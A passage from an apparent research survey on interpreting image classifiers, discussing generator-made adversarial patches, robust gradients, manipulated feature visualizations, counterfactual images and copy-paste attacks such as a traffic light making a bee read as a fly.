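Suppose a generator turns one latent number into two pixels of equal brightness, so its Jacobian is the column $(1, 1)$. If the pixel gradient is $(5, -3)$, the classifier's confidence rises fastest when the first pixel gets lighter and the second gets darker. This gradient is the sum of $(1, 1)$, which brightens both pixels, and $(4, -4)$, which increases the contrast between them. The latent gradient is $5 - 3 = 2$, and the contrast part contributes $4 - 4 = 0$ to it. A search over the latent number therefore brightens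 both pixels without adding any contrast, although contrast is by far the larger part of the pixel gradient.

A real generator filters out pixel patterns only partially. A small step along the latent gradient changes the picture in the direction $JJ^{\top}\nabla_x f$, where $J$ is the generator's Jacobian. This strengthens the patterns that the latent controls strongly and weakens the others. The BigGAN attack adjusts activations inside the generator, and an inner layer can have so many activations that few pixel patterns are impossible. The Jacobian also changes as the latent moves. A long search can therefore still produce odd pictures, particularly if it pushes the latent outside its usual range. Nguyen and colleagues limited each generator input to a range based on its values for real photographs, which improved the images substantially.

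This filtering fits a distinction that Olah and colleagues draw between restricting which images a search can reach and changing the route it takes. Describing the same images by different numbers changes which direction is steepest without changing which images are best, and it can make good solutions much easier to find. A generator does some of both, which may be why the latent search found stronger patches than the pixel search.

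An image made by a generator can also suggest what context a class depends on. Nguyen and colleagues consider a photograph of a lawn mower on grass that activates the "lawn mower" unit. The photograph alone doesn't show whether the grass matters. But if an image synthesized for that unit contains grass, they argue, we can be more confident that the network has learned to use grass to recognize lawn mowers. This would reveal an association between a feature and a class without a search through the data.

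The argument has a gap, however, because the generator also learned from photographs. If lawn mowers usually stood on grass in its training pictures, it may add grass whether or not the classifier responds to grass. Olah and colleagues warn of this problem with learned priors (models of what real images look like that constrain the search). They place the methods on a scale that starts with unconstrained search, which produces adversarial noise, and moves through random transformations and penalties on fine detail, then learned priors, to a search through real photographs. As the images become more realistic, the risk grows that a feature appears only because it usually accompanies the one the classifier responds to.

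Nguyen and colleagues report evidence that the overall structure of their images did not come from the generator, but their other results show how much readability depends on it. The images were best for CaffeNet, the network whose activations the generator had learned to invert. They were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a ResNet, whose design differs even more from CaffeNet's. The researchers suggest that depth may also have contributed, since gradients may travel less well through a deeper network. In either case, a less readable image doesn't mean that the ResNet had learned less meaningful features. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable the image was.

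### Classifiers whose gradients look like objects

Adversarial training on small pixel perturbations improves readability by changing the classifier. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) describes this training as a way to influence which features a network learns. People ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network trained to ignore them too is more likely to use the features people use.

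One test of this idea on ResNet-50 networks adjusted a picture to increase a single activation in the next-to-last layer, with no generator, blurring or penalty. For an ordinary network, the result often looked meaningless or much like the starting picture. For an adversarially trained network, recognisable features appeared. The same feature emerged from different starting pictures and even from noise. It also appeared in the real test photographs that activated the same unit most, which makes it less likely that the optimization had invented it.

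*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran, 2019) used one such network as an image generator. Raising a class score by gradient steps was enough to create pictures of the class, fill in missing regions and sharpen low-resolution images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) guided a diffusion model with a classifier's gradients and got better images when the classifier was adversarially trained.

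Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned, but they disagree about the cause. *MAGIC* (2022), which uses a mildly robust classifier to synthesize images, contrasts two explanations. One is that adversarial training makes the network learn higher-level features. The other is that it keeps the gradients close to the image manifold, the thin surface that realistic images form within the space of all possible pixel grids.

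Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, develop the second account. Split the gradient $g$ of a network's output into a part $g_{\text{on}}$ that runs along the manifold and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. Now add tiny random noise to a picture. The average squared change in the output is proportional to $\|g\|^2$, and if only the off-manifold part of the noise remains, it is proportional to $\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. The ratio

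$$\rho = \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

therefore measures two things at once: how much of the network's sensitivity to noise concerns unrealistic changes, and how far its gradient points away from realistic images. A network with a small $\rho$ is "off-manifold robust", and its gradient necessarily lies close to the manifold.

This result is close to a restatement, as the short derivation suggests, so it leaves open why robust training should make $\rho$ small. Srinivas and colleagues argue that such training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but the network needs to respond to realistic changes to tell classes apart. Ignoring unrealistic changes does not hurt its performance on the training images, so the penalty mostly shrinks $g_{\text{off}}$. They acknowledge that this is not a rigorous proof.

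Their experiments support the argument. They trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, with several kinds and strengths of robust training, and used a separate network to estimate which changes to a picture were realistic. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to unrealistic changes than to realistic ones. As the training grew stronger, sensitivity to unrealistic changes fell first, and the gradients came to resemble those of a diffusion model. The resemblance peaked at a moderate training strength. Beyond that, sensitivity to realistic changes also fell, as did accuracy and the resemblance. The higher-level-features account doesn't obviously predict such a peak, though it doesn't exclude one. The measure of resemblance was based on the activations of a network, AlexNet, rather than on human judgements.

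Even a perfectly aligned gradient could show a shortcut. Srinivas and colleagues expect the gradient of an ideal classifier to highlight the "signal", meaning every part of the picture that carries information about the label. They note that with many diverse classes, this may include the background. In the invented collection where a music stand accompanies every violin, the stand is part of the signal. A readable gradient could show the stand clearly, which would help anyone looking for shortcuts, but its readability would not mean that the classifier had learned what a violin is.

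The generator and adversarial training thus remove much the same part of the gradient, but adversarial training does this by making the network less sensitive to unrealistic patterns, while the generator only keeps those patterns out of the patch. An adversarially trained network may be studied because its features are easier to see, but it is a different network from the one most people would have deployed, and its shortcuts may be different.

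Casper, Nadeau and colleagues got more interpretable patches when adversarially trained classifiers scored the disguise, probably because those classifiers' gradients pointed towards recognisable objects. But the attacked network was an ordinary ResNet50, so the object a person recognises in a disguised patch may come more from the auxiliary classifiers than from anything the attacked network learned. The patches used to design copy-paste attacks avoid this particular problem because the team made them without the disguise terms.

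### Measuring readability with people

An image can look meaningful and still teach a viewer little about the network. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well images help people predict a network's activations. Participants saw reference images that activated one channel of an ImageNet network very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, or real photographs from ImageNet.

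In the first experiment, with 10 participants, people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Chance was 50%, and people who saw no references did little better. With photographs, people were also more confident, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment, with 23 participants, compared ways of showing the references. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. With nine images from each extreme of activation, as in the first experiment, it was 72% and 91%. Between the two experiments, accuracy hardly changed for photographs but fell ten percentage points for synthetic images, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

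Experts did no better than lay people. It also made little difference whether the researchers picked channels known for clear visualizations or chose them at random, which counts against the suspicion that published examples are unusually easy to interpret.

Synthetic images helped, but the photographs that Borowski and colleagues had intended as a simple baseline helped more. The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the question was also about photographs. The researchers reply that people explain a network mainly to understand how it treats natural inputs. That reply is convincing for copy-paste attacks, which also concern natural inputs, but less so for defending against optimized stickers.

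The experiment doesn't directly measure how readable adversarial patches are. Participants predicted the activation of a channel inside the network, not a wrong label, and the synthetic images were made without a generator like BigGAN. The two photographs in each question also came from opposite extremes of activation, which made the task as easy as possible. With less extreme photographs, both kinds of reference would probably have helped less. Still, the experiment used a better standard than whether an image looks realistic, because a person who understands a patch should be able to predict what the network will do with a new picture.

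### A named feature may not be the cause

This kind of search favours features like the coloured circles in the patch that made a classifier label bees as flies. The circles are coarse enough to survive blurring, and BigGAN can produce them easily because ImageNet contains plenty of round, colourful things. If the classifier responded equally to circles and to a fine texture, the search would tend to return the circles.

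The optimisation could also produce circles with a texture on them. Random transformations favour coarse patterns and a learned prior favours familiar ones, but neither removes every other pattern from the patch. The circles a person identifies may therefore not be what causes the error.

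## Classifier shortcut or generator artifact

A texture hidden among the coloured circles is one way a readable patch can mislead. Some other ways involve no fault in the classifier.

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes a program that found photographs that make a network more likely to label a redbone as a vizsla, another dog breed, when pasted into the redbone's picture. Several of these photographs share brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, so even with real photographs, inspection alone doesn't reveal which feature matters.

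A disguised patch may also keep features of the target class. The same program, searching for photographs that make a network label a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant, returned pictures of African elephants. These passed a filter that removed photographs for which the network's ten most likely answers included the target class, but as patches they show only that the two kinds of elephant look alike.

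Some errors could come from the generator. BigGAN's images may contain textures that don't appear in photographs, and training a classifier on photographs does little to make it ignore them. If such a texture raises the score for "fly", the network is vulnerable to it, but no real object will trigger the error.

The generator can also add objects by association, like the grass under a lawn mower. The thesis *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) lists spurious pairings of this kind, such as gender with makeup, as a key limitation of generated images in work on reducing bias. They are hard to rule out here because BigGAN and the classifier both learned from ImageNet, so the classifier could have learned any pairing that BigGAN picked up there and used it as a genuine shortcut.

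### A crane that works as a pufferfish

One of the patches that Casper, Nadeau and colleagues printed has "pufferfish" as its target class. To them it clearly depicts a crane, and the ResNet50 classifies it as one when the patch fills the whole picture. But they noticed that its patterning and colouring resemble a pufferfish's.

Size may explain how both can be true. In a scene 224 pixels wide, the patch is 56 pixels wide. A line 8 pixels wide in the enlarged patch shrinks to 2 pixels in the scene, where a slight blur can nearly erase it. An area of colour that fills half the patch still fills half of it after shrinking. The crane's finer details may therefore fade while the pufferfish colouring remains. The team suggests, as a possible reading rather than a measured result, that the search exploited this "size bias".

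They concede that the more a patch resembles its target, the less disguised, and arguably the less adversarial, it is. They reply that the disguise class is generally much more prominent in these patches than the target class, and that recognising pufferfish features is a very different task for someone who already knows the target is a pufferfish. They also expect some screening, because few attacks always succeed on ImageNet and this search has to satisfy many conditions at once.

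The point about prior knowledge is the most interesting, but if knowing the target makes its features easier to see, the team's own impression of pufferfish colouring is open to the same doubt. The point about screening more or less amounts to an admission that this patch is a failure. None of the replies settles which part of the patch the classifier used. If it used the colouring, it merely associated pufferfish colours with pufferfish, which is not a shortcut. Recolouring the crane, or enlarging the patch in steps and recording when the label changes, would help to show which part mattered.

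### Readable images that don't match the network's behaviour

Feature visualizations raise the same problem in a more extreme form. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualizations are unrelated to how the networks process photographs.

The "fooling circuit" consists of six units, one of which is a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimized images. The circuit passes on the signal from a feather-detecting unit when the input is a photograph, and from a doughnut unit when it is an optimized image. A researcher who visualizes the circuit's output therefore sees a doughnut, even though in photographs the output responds only to feathers. A variant could display any picture, including the Mona Lisa. Falsifying every visualization in the last layer of Inception-V1 reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1%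 to 68.7%.

The team also used a method that doesn't require a detector. Optimized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the team added filters that stay at zero until the activation exceeds anything a photograph produces. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

An auditor could find such additions by inspecting the network's architecture. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, removed that giveaway by retraining the existing weights. A visualization search starts from something close to random noise and follows the gradient, so it is enough to reshape the unit's response along the route from there to a chosen image. On that route, they train the response to follow

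$$f(q) = C - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert q^{t} - q \rVert^2$$

where $q$ describes the current image, $q^{t}$ the chosen one, and $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants, with $\gamma$ positive. The gradient of this function always points towards $q^{t}$. A second loss term keeps the network's activations on photographs close to their original values.

Bareeva and colleagues manipulated a ResNet-50 so that its visualization for "wolf spider" took on the eyes and fur pattern of a Dalmatian, while accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%. They also rigged a weapon detector to label assault rifles as harmless, then changed the visualization of its rifle feature into a penguin. The feature still separated rifles from other images perfectly. Checking which photographs activated the feature most would have exposed the deception, since none of the top 100 showed that kind of penguin. This check can be fooled, because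 earlier work they cite manipulated the top photographs as well.

All of this requires someone to tamper with the network. Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1, and the result is more worrying for ordinary networks. They compared, layer by layer, the activations caused by photographs of a class with those caused by the class's visualization. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of unrelated classes. They became more similar only in the last third.

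They also proved a limit on what a visualization can guarantee. Suppose a person knows a unit's highest and lowest possible responses, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, and the images that cause them. Guessing the midpoint for every new image gives an error of at most $(f_{\max}-f_{\min})/2$. For neural networks in general, no other way of using that information guarantees a smaller error, because there is always another network that has the same two extreme images but responds differently to other images. This worst-case result doesn't show that trained networks are this unpredictable.

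An attack patch is harder to discredit than a visualization because it involves a weaker claim. The network really does misclassify an image that is fifteen-sixteenths photograph. There is also no suggestion that anyone had tampered with the ResNet50 that Casper, Nadeau and colleagues attacked.

The criticism does apply once someone names the object in the patch and predicts that other such objects will have the same effect. That prediction depends on the network processing the patch much as it processes a photograph of the object, an assumption that failed in the Inception-V1 check. That check used visualizations made with Olah and colleagues' method rather than an image generator, so BigGAN patches might do better. Comparing the activations for the circles patch with those for photographs of traffic lights and flies would be an easy way to find out. Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use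 visualizations for exploration but not confirmation seems right for patches too.

### Counterfactual images with and without a generator

Research on counterfactual explanations has gone further in separating the classifier's contribution from the generator's. A counterfactual is a picture edited so that the classifier's output changes, and researchers usually make the edit with a generator. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that the edit may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator has learned about realistic images, or an artifact of the optimization.

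Their method does not use a generator. For a brain scan classified as healthy, the program finds the most similar scan classified as diseased. It has already identified a minimal set of pixels sufficient for the "diseased" label by masking parts of that second scan. It then shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy scan step by step towards the values in that set, until the classifier's label changes. If this fails, it tries a larger rectangle. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, and report that the edited images stayed closer to the originals than those from generative methods.

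Every edit can now be traced to the classifier and to real pixel values, but nothing keeps the edits medically plausible. Kelly and colleagues accept this because a meaningless change that produces a diagnosis reveals a flaw worth exposing. But like pixel attacks, the method can produce edits that don't reveal an association anyone can name.

He and Gori (2026) leave out the classifier in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*. They use the generator StyleGAN2 to separate what two sets of medical images have in common from what is specific to each, and swap only the specific part. They intend this as a better explanation, but it could also serve as a control. If a feature also changes in these images, seeing it change in a classifier-guided edit is weak evidence that the classifier uses it.

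A third approach keeps both networks and checks the result on a copy of the classifier. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) train a new network with different initial random weights to imitate the original's outputs. They then measure the percentage of edits that changed the original's answer and also change the copy's. As in Crawford and colleagues' test, an accident of one network should not carry over to the copy. The table gives this percentage for four methods, all using a diffusion model to keep the edits realistic. The classifiers are ResNet-18 networks, and SCE is the team's own method.

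| Method | Smiling faces | Smiling faces, with a planted copyright tag | Tumour tissue, with hospital as a confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 98.0 | 55.9 | 29.2 |
| DiME | 91.0 | 12.4 | 44.6 |
| FastDiME | 78.0 | 14.8 | 60.0 |
| SCE | 92.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On the tagged faces, about seven in eight of DiME's successful edits had no such effect on the copy. A generator can evidently keep an edit realistic without making it meaningful. The team attributes this to small accidental bumps in a classifier's output, where a search can get stuck even among realistic images. SCE avoids many of them by following the gradients of a smoothed imitation of the classifier. Using an imitation may also give SCE an advantage in a test that uses another one.

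The generator still helped a great deal. On synthetic images of a square against a plain background, SCE's rate was 96.1% with the diffusion model and 41.4% without it. Removing a generator to avoid its artifacts will probably lead to more adversarial noise.

Passing the test on a copy doesn't prove that an edit is meaningful either. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that a meaningless edit can score well if it happens to transfer between the models. They therefore give most weight to whether retraining on the edits improves accuracy on real, held-out photographs. A generator artifact should do little to improve that accuracy.

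The method encodes a photograph as a list of numbers, splits the list into components, changes one or two of them and decodes the result with a diffusion model. The decoder is designed to return the original picture when nothing is edited, so its general texture should not by itself change the classifier's prediction. An edit counts as verified only if the real classifier's prediction changes and a second encoding shows that the component moved in the intended direction.

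They applied this to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs. Editing a component automatically labeled "tracks" produced 40 verified changes in the classifier's answer. The edited pictures showed that the label was misleading, because the component represented a central view down a receding track, not rails in general. After retraining on these edits, average accuracy across groups with and without the feature rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is a small gain in one classifier, and the paper's first author decided which components were spurious, but it links a feature found with a generator to mistakes on real photographs. The check is less useful against learned pairings, because a decoder that changes the intended component may also add whatever usually appears with it.

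### Tests that could separate the causes

For the BigGAN patches, there is partial evidence on some of the possible tests, and the others remain proposals.

| Test | If the error or feature remains | If it disappears | Status for BigGAN patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a generator trained on other pictures | The classifier is the likelier source | BigGAN's textures or pairings are suspect | Proposal |
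| Try other classifiers | Networks share the cause, which may be an object or a texture | The cause may be an accident of one network | Partly done |
| Remove fine texture | Coarse shapes and colours are enough | Texture matters, or the object is no longer recognisable | Partly done, by printing |
| Keep the colours and shape but change the object | The object's name is too specific | Something else about the object matters | Proposal |
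| Repeat the search on a network without the shortcut | The generator or the search supplies the feature | The shortcut is the likely source | Proposal |

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues also ran a test without a generator, though they didn't try a different one. They optimized whole images, with no source photograph, to activate the output for a single class. The images for "fly" gave only limited evidence of traffic-light-like features. They suggest that the lights may work only in combination with a bee, which this kind of image can't show. A quirk of BigGAN could also explain the difference, although the success of a real traffic light makes that less likely.

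They also used BigGAN to make patches with the same target class, "fly", but different source classes. The patches for traffic lights looked different from those for bees. If BigGAN produced the circles whenever the target was "fly", both sets of patches should have had them, so the classifier's response to the rest of the scene probably shapes the patch.

The evidence from other classifiers is harder to interpret. The patches that transferred to a separate ResNet50 came from a search against seven networks at once, including AlexNet and a vision transformer. Such a search favours features that networks share, so the transfer doesn't show how many patches from an ordinary search on one network rely on shared features. Testing these single-network patches on other networks would show this.

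It would also help separate two kinds of error that Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell distinguish. They attribute some errors to biases in the dataset, as when the presence of a young child makes a network label a tandem bicycle as a tricycle, and others to the way a particular network represents images, as when it treats parallel lines as a spatula. Networks trained on the same photographs should share the first kind of error more often than the second.

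To test for texture, one could split a patch $b$ into a blurred copy and the fine detail that the blur removes:

$$b_{\text{low}} = G_\sigma * b, \qquad b_{\text{high}} = b - b_{\text{low}}$$

Here $G_\sigma *$ is a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$. If the blurred copy raises the target confidence nearly as much as the full patch, the fine detail isn't needed. If the detail has the same effect when added to an unrelated picture, the object isn't needed. If neither works alone, the error depends on the combination. Printing resembled the first half of this test, but without control over how much detail was removed.

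A test of colour and shape would change one at a time. For the traffic light, the test objects could be three coloured discs on a dark rectangle and a traffic light in shades of grey. If the discs make the network label a bee as a fly and the grey traffic light doesn't, the association is between the fly label and coloured circles.

Repeating the search on a network without the shortcut would be the most direct test, but an ordinary ImageNet classifier doesn't come with a shortcut-free version. A repaired classifier, such as the one for freight and passenger cars, might work. If a new search on it still produced pictures of receding tracks, either the repair had failed or the tracks were coming from the generator.

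## From a reading of the network to a pasted photograph

The final test uses an ordinary photograph of a traffic light, which BigGAN had no part in making. If pasting in the photograph causes the same error as the patch, that error can't be due to the generator.

The test starts with someone who studies the network and names a feature that seems to favour a class. They use it to predict a particular error, such as the label "fly" for a bee next to a traffic light. Then they paste a photograph of the feature into pictures of the source class and measure the change in target confidence:

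$$\Delta p_t(x,q) = p_t(x \oplus q) - p_t(x)$$

Here $x$ is the source image, $q$ is the photograph, $x \oplus q$ is $x$ with $q$ pasted in, and $p_t$ is the target confidence.

A copy-paste attack tests an interpretation of a network only if the interpretation is used to predict the result beforehand. If someone pastes in objects until a label changes and only then thinks of a reason, the attack hasn't tested that reason. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues point out that it is easy to come up with an interpretation of a network and harder to show that it leads to a useful understanding. Their attacks and the earlier ones they built on differ mostly in where the prediction came from.

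### Comparing two classes on a map of activations

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. They ran a million training pictures through the network and kept the activations from one random position in each. A program arranged these activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and made a feature visualization of each average. They call the resulting grid of images an activation atlas.

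To connect the cells with classes, they estimated how much a set of activations $h$ contributes to the score $z_c$ of class $c$:

$$a_c(h) = h \cdot \nabla_h z_c$$

The gradient gives the rate at which the score rises with each activation. Multiplying each activation by its rate and adding up the results gives the contribution, provided that the score depends roughly linearly on the activations. For two similar classes, the team arranged the visualizations from left to right by the difference between their contributions to the two scores.

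Most of what appeared was unsurprising. According to OpenAI, whose researchers made the atlas with Google's, the frying pans were squarish and the woks rounder and deeper, but there were also noodles on the wok side. In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the diver's side had something round, shiny and metallic that also contributed strongly to "steam locomotive". The team concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", they found something like a baseball on the shark's side.

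They tested each of these readings by pasting an image patch onto a photograph. A small baseball changed the label of a grey whale to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". In a Google post with the same title, Carter (2019) explains that the network seems to confuse the red stitching with a shark's open mouth. Noodles changed the label of a frying pan to "wok", although they lowered confidence in the original class less than the other patches did.

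The noodles and the baseball probably work for different reasons. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set simply had more pictures of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles, which would make the noodles a shortcut learned from the data. Baseballs presumably don't appear next to sharks very often. In that case the network has learned a detector for red and white patterns that responds to two unrelated things, and a person who looked through the shark photographs would have had no reason to think of baseballs. (Whether people could have found such associations in the data is a question for later.)

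The team tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training pictures of the source class, and the patches changed the label to the target class in about 40% of them. Choosing the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each picture raised this to about 50%. OpenAI reports 45% for the noodles and up to 93% for some patches that exploit shared detectors, so the success rate must have varied a lot from patch to patch.

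Carter and colleagues compared each patch with one made of random noise, to check that the patch wasn't just hiding evidence for the original class. This control is sensible, but if the photograph counts as a success whenever any corner and size works, the noise patch should also be tested in every corner and at every size. The researchers acknowledge that optimized adversarial patches are far more reliable, that many class comparisons suggest no patch, and that they tested only one network.

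### Reading one neuron at a time

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, based their predictions on the individual units, or neurons, in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18. This network classified scenes, such as corridors and swimming holes, instead of ImageNet objects. They had pictures in which people had marked every pixel that belonged to a concept such as water or a chair. For each neuron they took the 0.5% of pixels with the highest activation and looked for the concept $C$ that best covered the same area:

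$$\text{IoU}(n,C) = \frac{\text{pixels where neuron } n \text{ is active and } C \text{ is present}}{\text{pixels where at least one of these is true}}$$

If a neuron is active on 200 pixels, a concept covers 300 and they share 100, the score is 100/400, or 0.25.

The new step was to combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The program started with single concepts, kept the ten best, added another concept to each, and repeated the process. One neuron's description became "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for combinations of up to ten, a large relative gain but still a poor overlap. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

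Such neurons are useful for finding errors. The layer comes right before the output, so the weight between a neuron and a class shows how strongly the neuron contributes to that class. A neuron that contributed strongly to "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photo of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

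Mu and Andreas also tried their examples on other networks trained on the same scenes. The igloo did not cause this error across these networks, so they concluded that the confusion was an artifact of one model. The non-blue-water neuron contributed to "swimming hole", and when they coloured the water in a picture blue, several networks changed their answer to "grotto". They took this as a sign of a bias in the training data. The prediction was looser in this case, though, because the neuron's description implied only that the picture would become less like a swimming hole, not that the networks would answer "grotto".

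Size and position mattered too. If the pasted object was too small, the label usually didn't change. The igloo worked quite reliably at other sizes and positions, but a cradle pasted onto a street to produce the label "fire escape" was less reliable. Washing machines pasted onto a forest path sometimes produced the intended label, "viaduct", and sometimes "aqueduct".

Mu and Andreas used the same approach on a text model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. One of its neurons responded to the word "nobody" and made the answer "contradiction" more likely. When the first sentence said that three women were preparing a meal, the model correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as following from it. When Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which may or may not be true, the model labelled it a contradiction.

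These descriptions can include only concepts that people have marked in the pictures, and they miss anything the network represents across several neurons. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, add that the descriptions cover only a neuron's highest activations. A pasted object may activate the neuron moderately, in a range the description doesn't cover. Mu and Andreas also warn against treating a description as proof of what causes an answer.

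Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the logical formulas with ordinary phrases. For each neuron they collected the 15 pictures that activated it most, with the active regions marked. They had trained a captioning model on about 60,000 descriptions that people had written for such sets of regions. Their program chooses the phrase $d$ with the highest value of

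$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of regions and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The first term favours phrases that fit the regions. The second penalises phrases that people would use for almost any neuron.

The program described one neuron in an ImageNet classifier as responding to animals and vehicles. The neuron's weights gave it a strong influence on the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". Hernandez and colleagues pasted animals or vehicles into three pictures that had contained neither. When they added a military vehicle, the network classified the picture as "amphibian". They give no success rate for such attacks.

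The ImageNet class called "amphibian" is the amphibious vehicle, though they present this example as a vehicle mistaken for an animal. ImageNet's rules don't allow one class to contain another, and a class for the animal group would contain its separate frog and salamander classes. Labeling a military vehicle as an amphibious one is a small error, so the example is closer to the large baseball, which the network called a baseball, than to the small one.

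Their better evidence comes from changing the network instead of the picture. They trained a classifier on photographs of ten classes, with the correct class name written in a corner of half the photographs, and tested it on pictures labeled with random class names. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on pictures without the misleading text. They used the descriptions to find neurons that respond to text and removed 13 of them, which raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Removing neurons without using the descriptions raised it by less than one point. The descriptions had evidently helped them find neurons that contributed to the error, but removing those neurons recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

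### From coloured circles to a traffic light

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues made their predictions by looking through class-universal patches for anything that resembled a natural object. The patches meant to make the network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, so they pasted photographs of traffic lights into pictures of bees.

In the lead example, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". Its confidence in "fly" was at most 45% before, and its confidence in "bee" was at most 3% afterwards, so the odds of "fly" against "bee" rose at least 39-fold. This is a large change, even though the network was not very confident in "bee" to begin with.

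Another set of patches, designed to make the network label Indian elephants as African elephants, suggested that it associates the colour blue with African elephants. Pasting a blue object into a picture of an Indian elephant could change the label to "African elephant". The feature here is a colour rather than a specific object, so any blue object might work.

To see whether a simpler method would have suggested the same photographs, the team examined class impressions, which are whole images optimized for a single class. The impressions for "fly" showed few signs of traffic lights, and those for African elephants looked no bluer than those for Indian elephants.

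The difference between the two searches helps to explain this. From the softmax formula, the odds between a target class $t$ and a source class $s$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{p_s} = z_t - z_s$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trunk adds 5 to the scores of both kinds of elephant, while blue adds 1 to the African elephant's score and nothing to the Indian elephant's. A search for the image with the highest African elephant score will mostly add trunks. But adding another trunk to a picture of an Indian elephant would raise both scores equally and leave the odds of African over Indian unchanged. Adding blue multiplies those odds by $e$, or about 2.7. A patch optimized on pictures of Indian elephants will therefore tend towards blue.

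This simple sum leaves out features that work only in combination with a bee. A search that starts from bee pictures can find those features too.

The comparison is less damaging to activation atlases than it may appear. Carter and colleagues plotted the difference between two classes, which removes features they share, such as trunks, whereas the class impressions showed each class separately. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues also judged the impressions by eye, already knowing to look for traffic lights and blue. They describe the two methods as comparable but not redundant, which seems about right.

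| Source of the prediction | Can the user choose both classes? | Example | Published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation atlas (Carter and colleagues) | Yes | Frying pan with noodles → wok | Sets of ten patches, 1,000 pictures per class |
| Logical description of a neuron (Mu and Andreas) | No | Corridor with igloo → clean room | Single examples, tried on four networks and at several sizes and positions |
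| Phrase describing a neuron (Hernandez and colleagues) | No | Military vehicle → amphibian | Three source pictures |
| Feature-level patches (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues) | Yes | Bee with traffic light → fly | Best 6 of 50 source pictures |

The second column matters to anyone concerned about a specific error. Someone who wants to know what could make a network mistake a bee for a fly can't easily start from neurons, because studying a neuron leads to whichever errors it happens to support, and these may not include the bee-fly confusion.

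### How much choice went into the examples

For each attack, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues tried pasting up to ten photographs into pictures of the source class. They showed the 6 pictures out of 50 in which the target confidence rose most. The average confidences they report, before and after pasting, are for those six.

Choosing the best six of 50 bee pictures would produce a gain even if the pasted photograph had no systematic effect. If the changes in the fly score were random and normally distributed around zero, the six largest would still average about 1.6 standard deviations above zero. Choosing the best of ten photographs as well would raise this average further.

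Selection alone probably doesn't explain a jump to 97%, because chance variation in a small effect would rarely produce one that large. But the six chosen pictures can't show how common the error is. The traffic light might work on most bees or on only a handful. The rates Carter and colleagues report over 1,000 pictures are more informative, though their individual examples are less dramatic. The BigGAN team call their own evaluation a proof of concept and say it needs more rigorous work.

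In one exception to the limit of ten photographs, the team pasted bees into pictures of traffic lights, guided by their separate patches for making the network label traffic lights as flies. They don't claim that the results are adversarial. That claim would be odd, since a network that labels a small bee "fly" has confused two similar insects.

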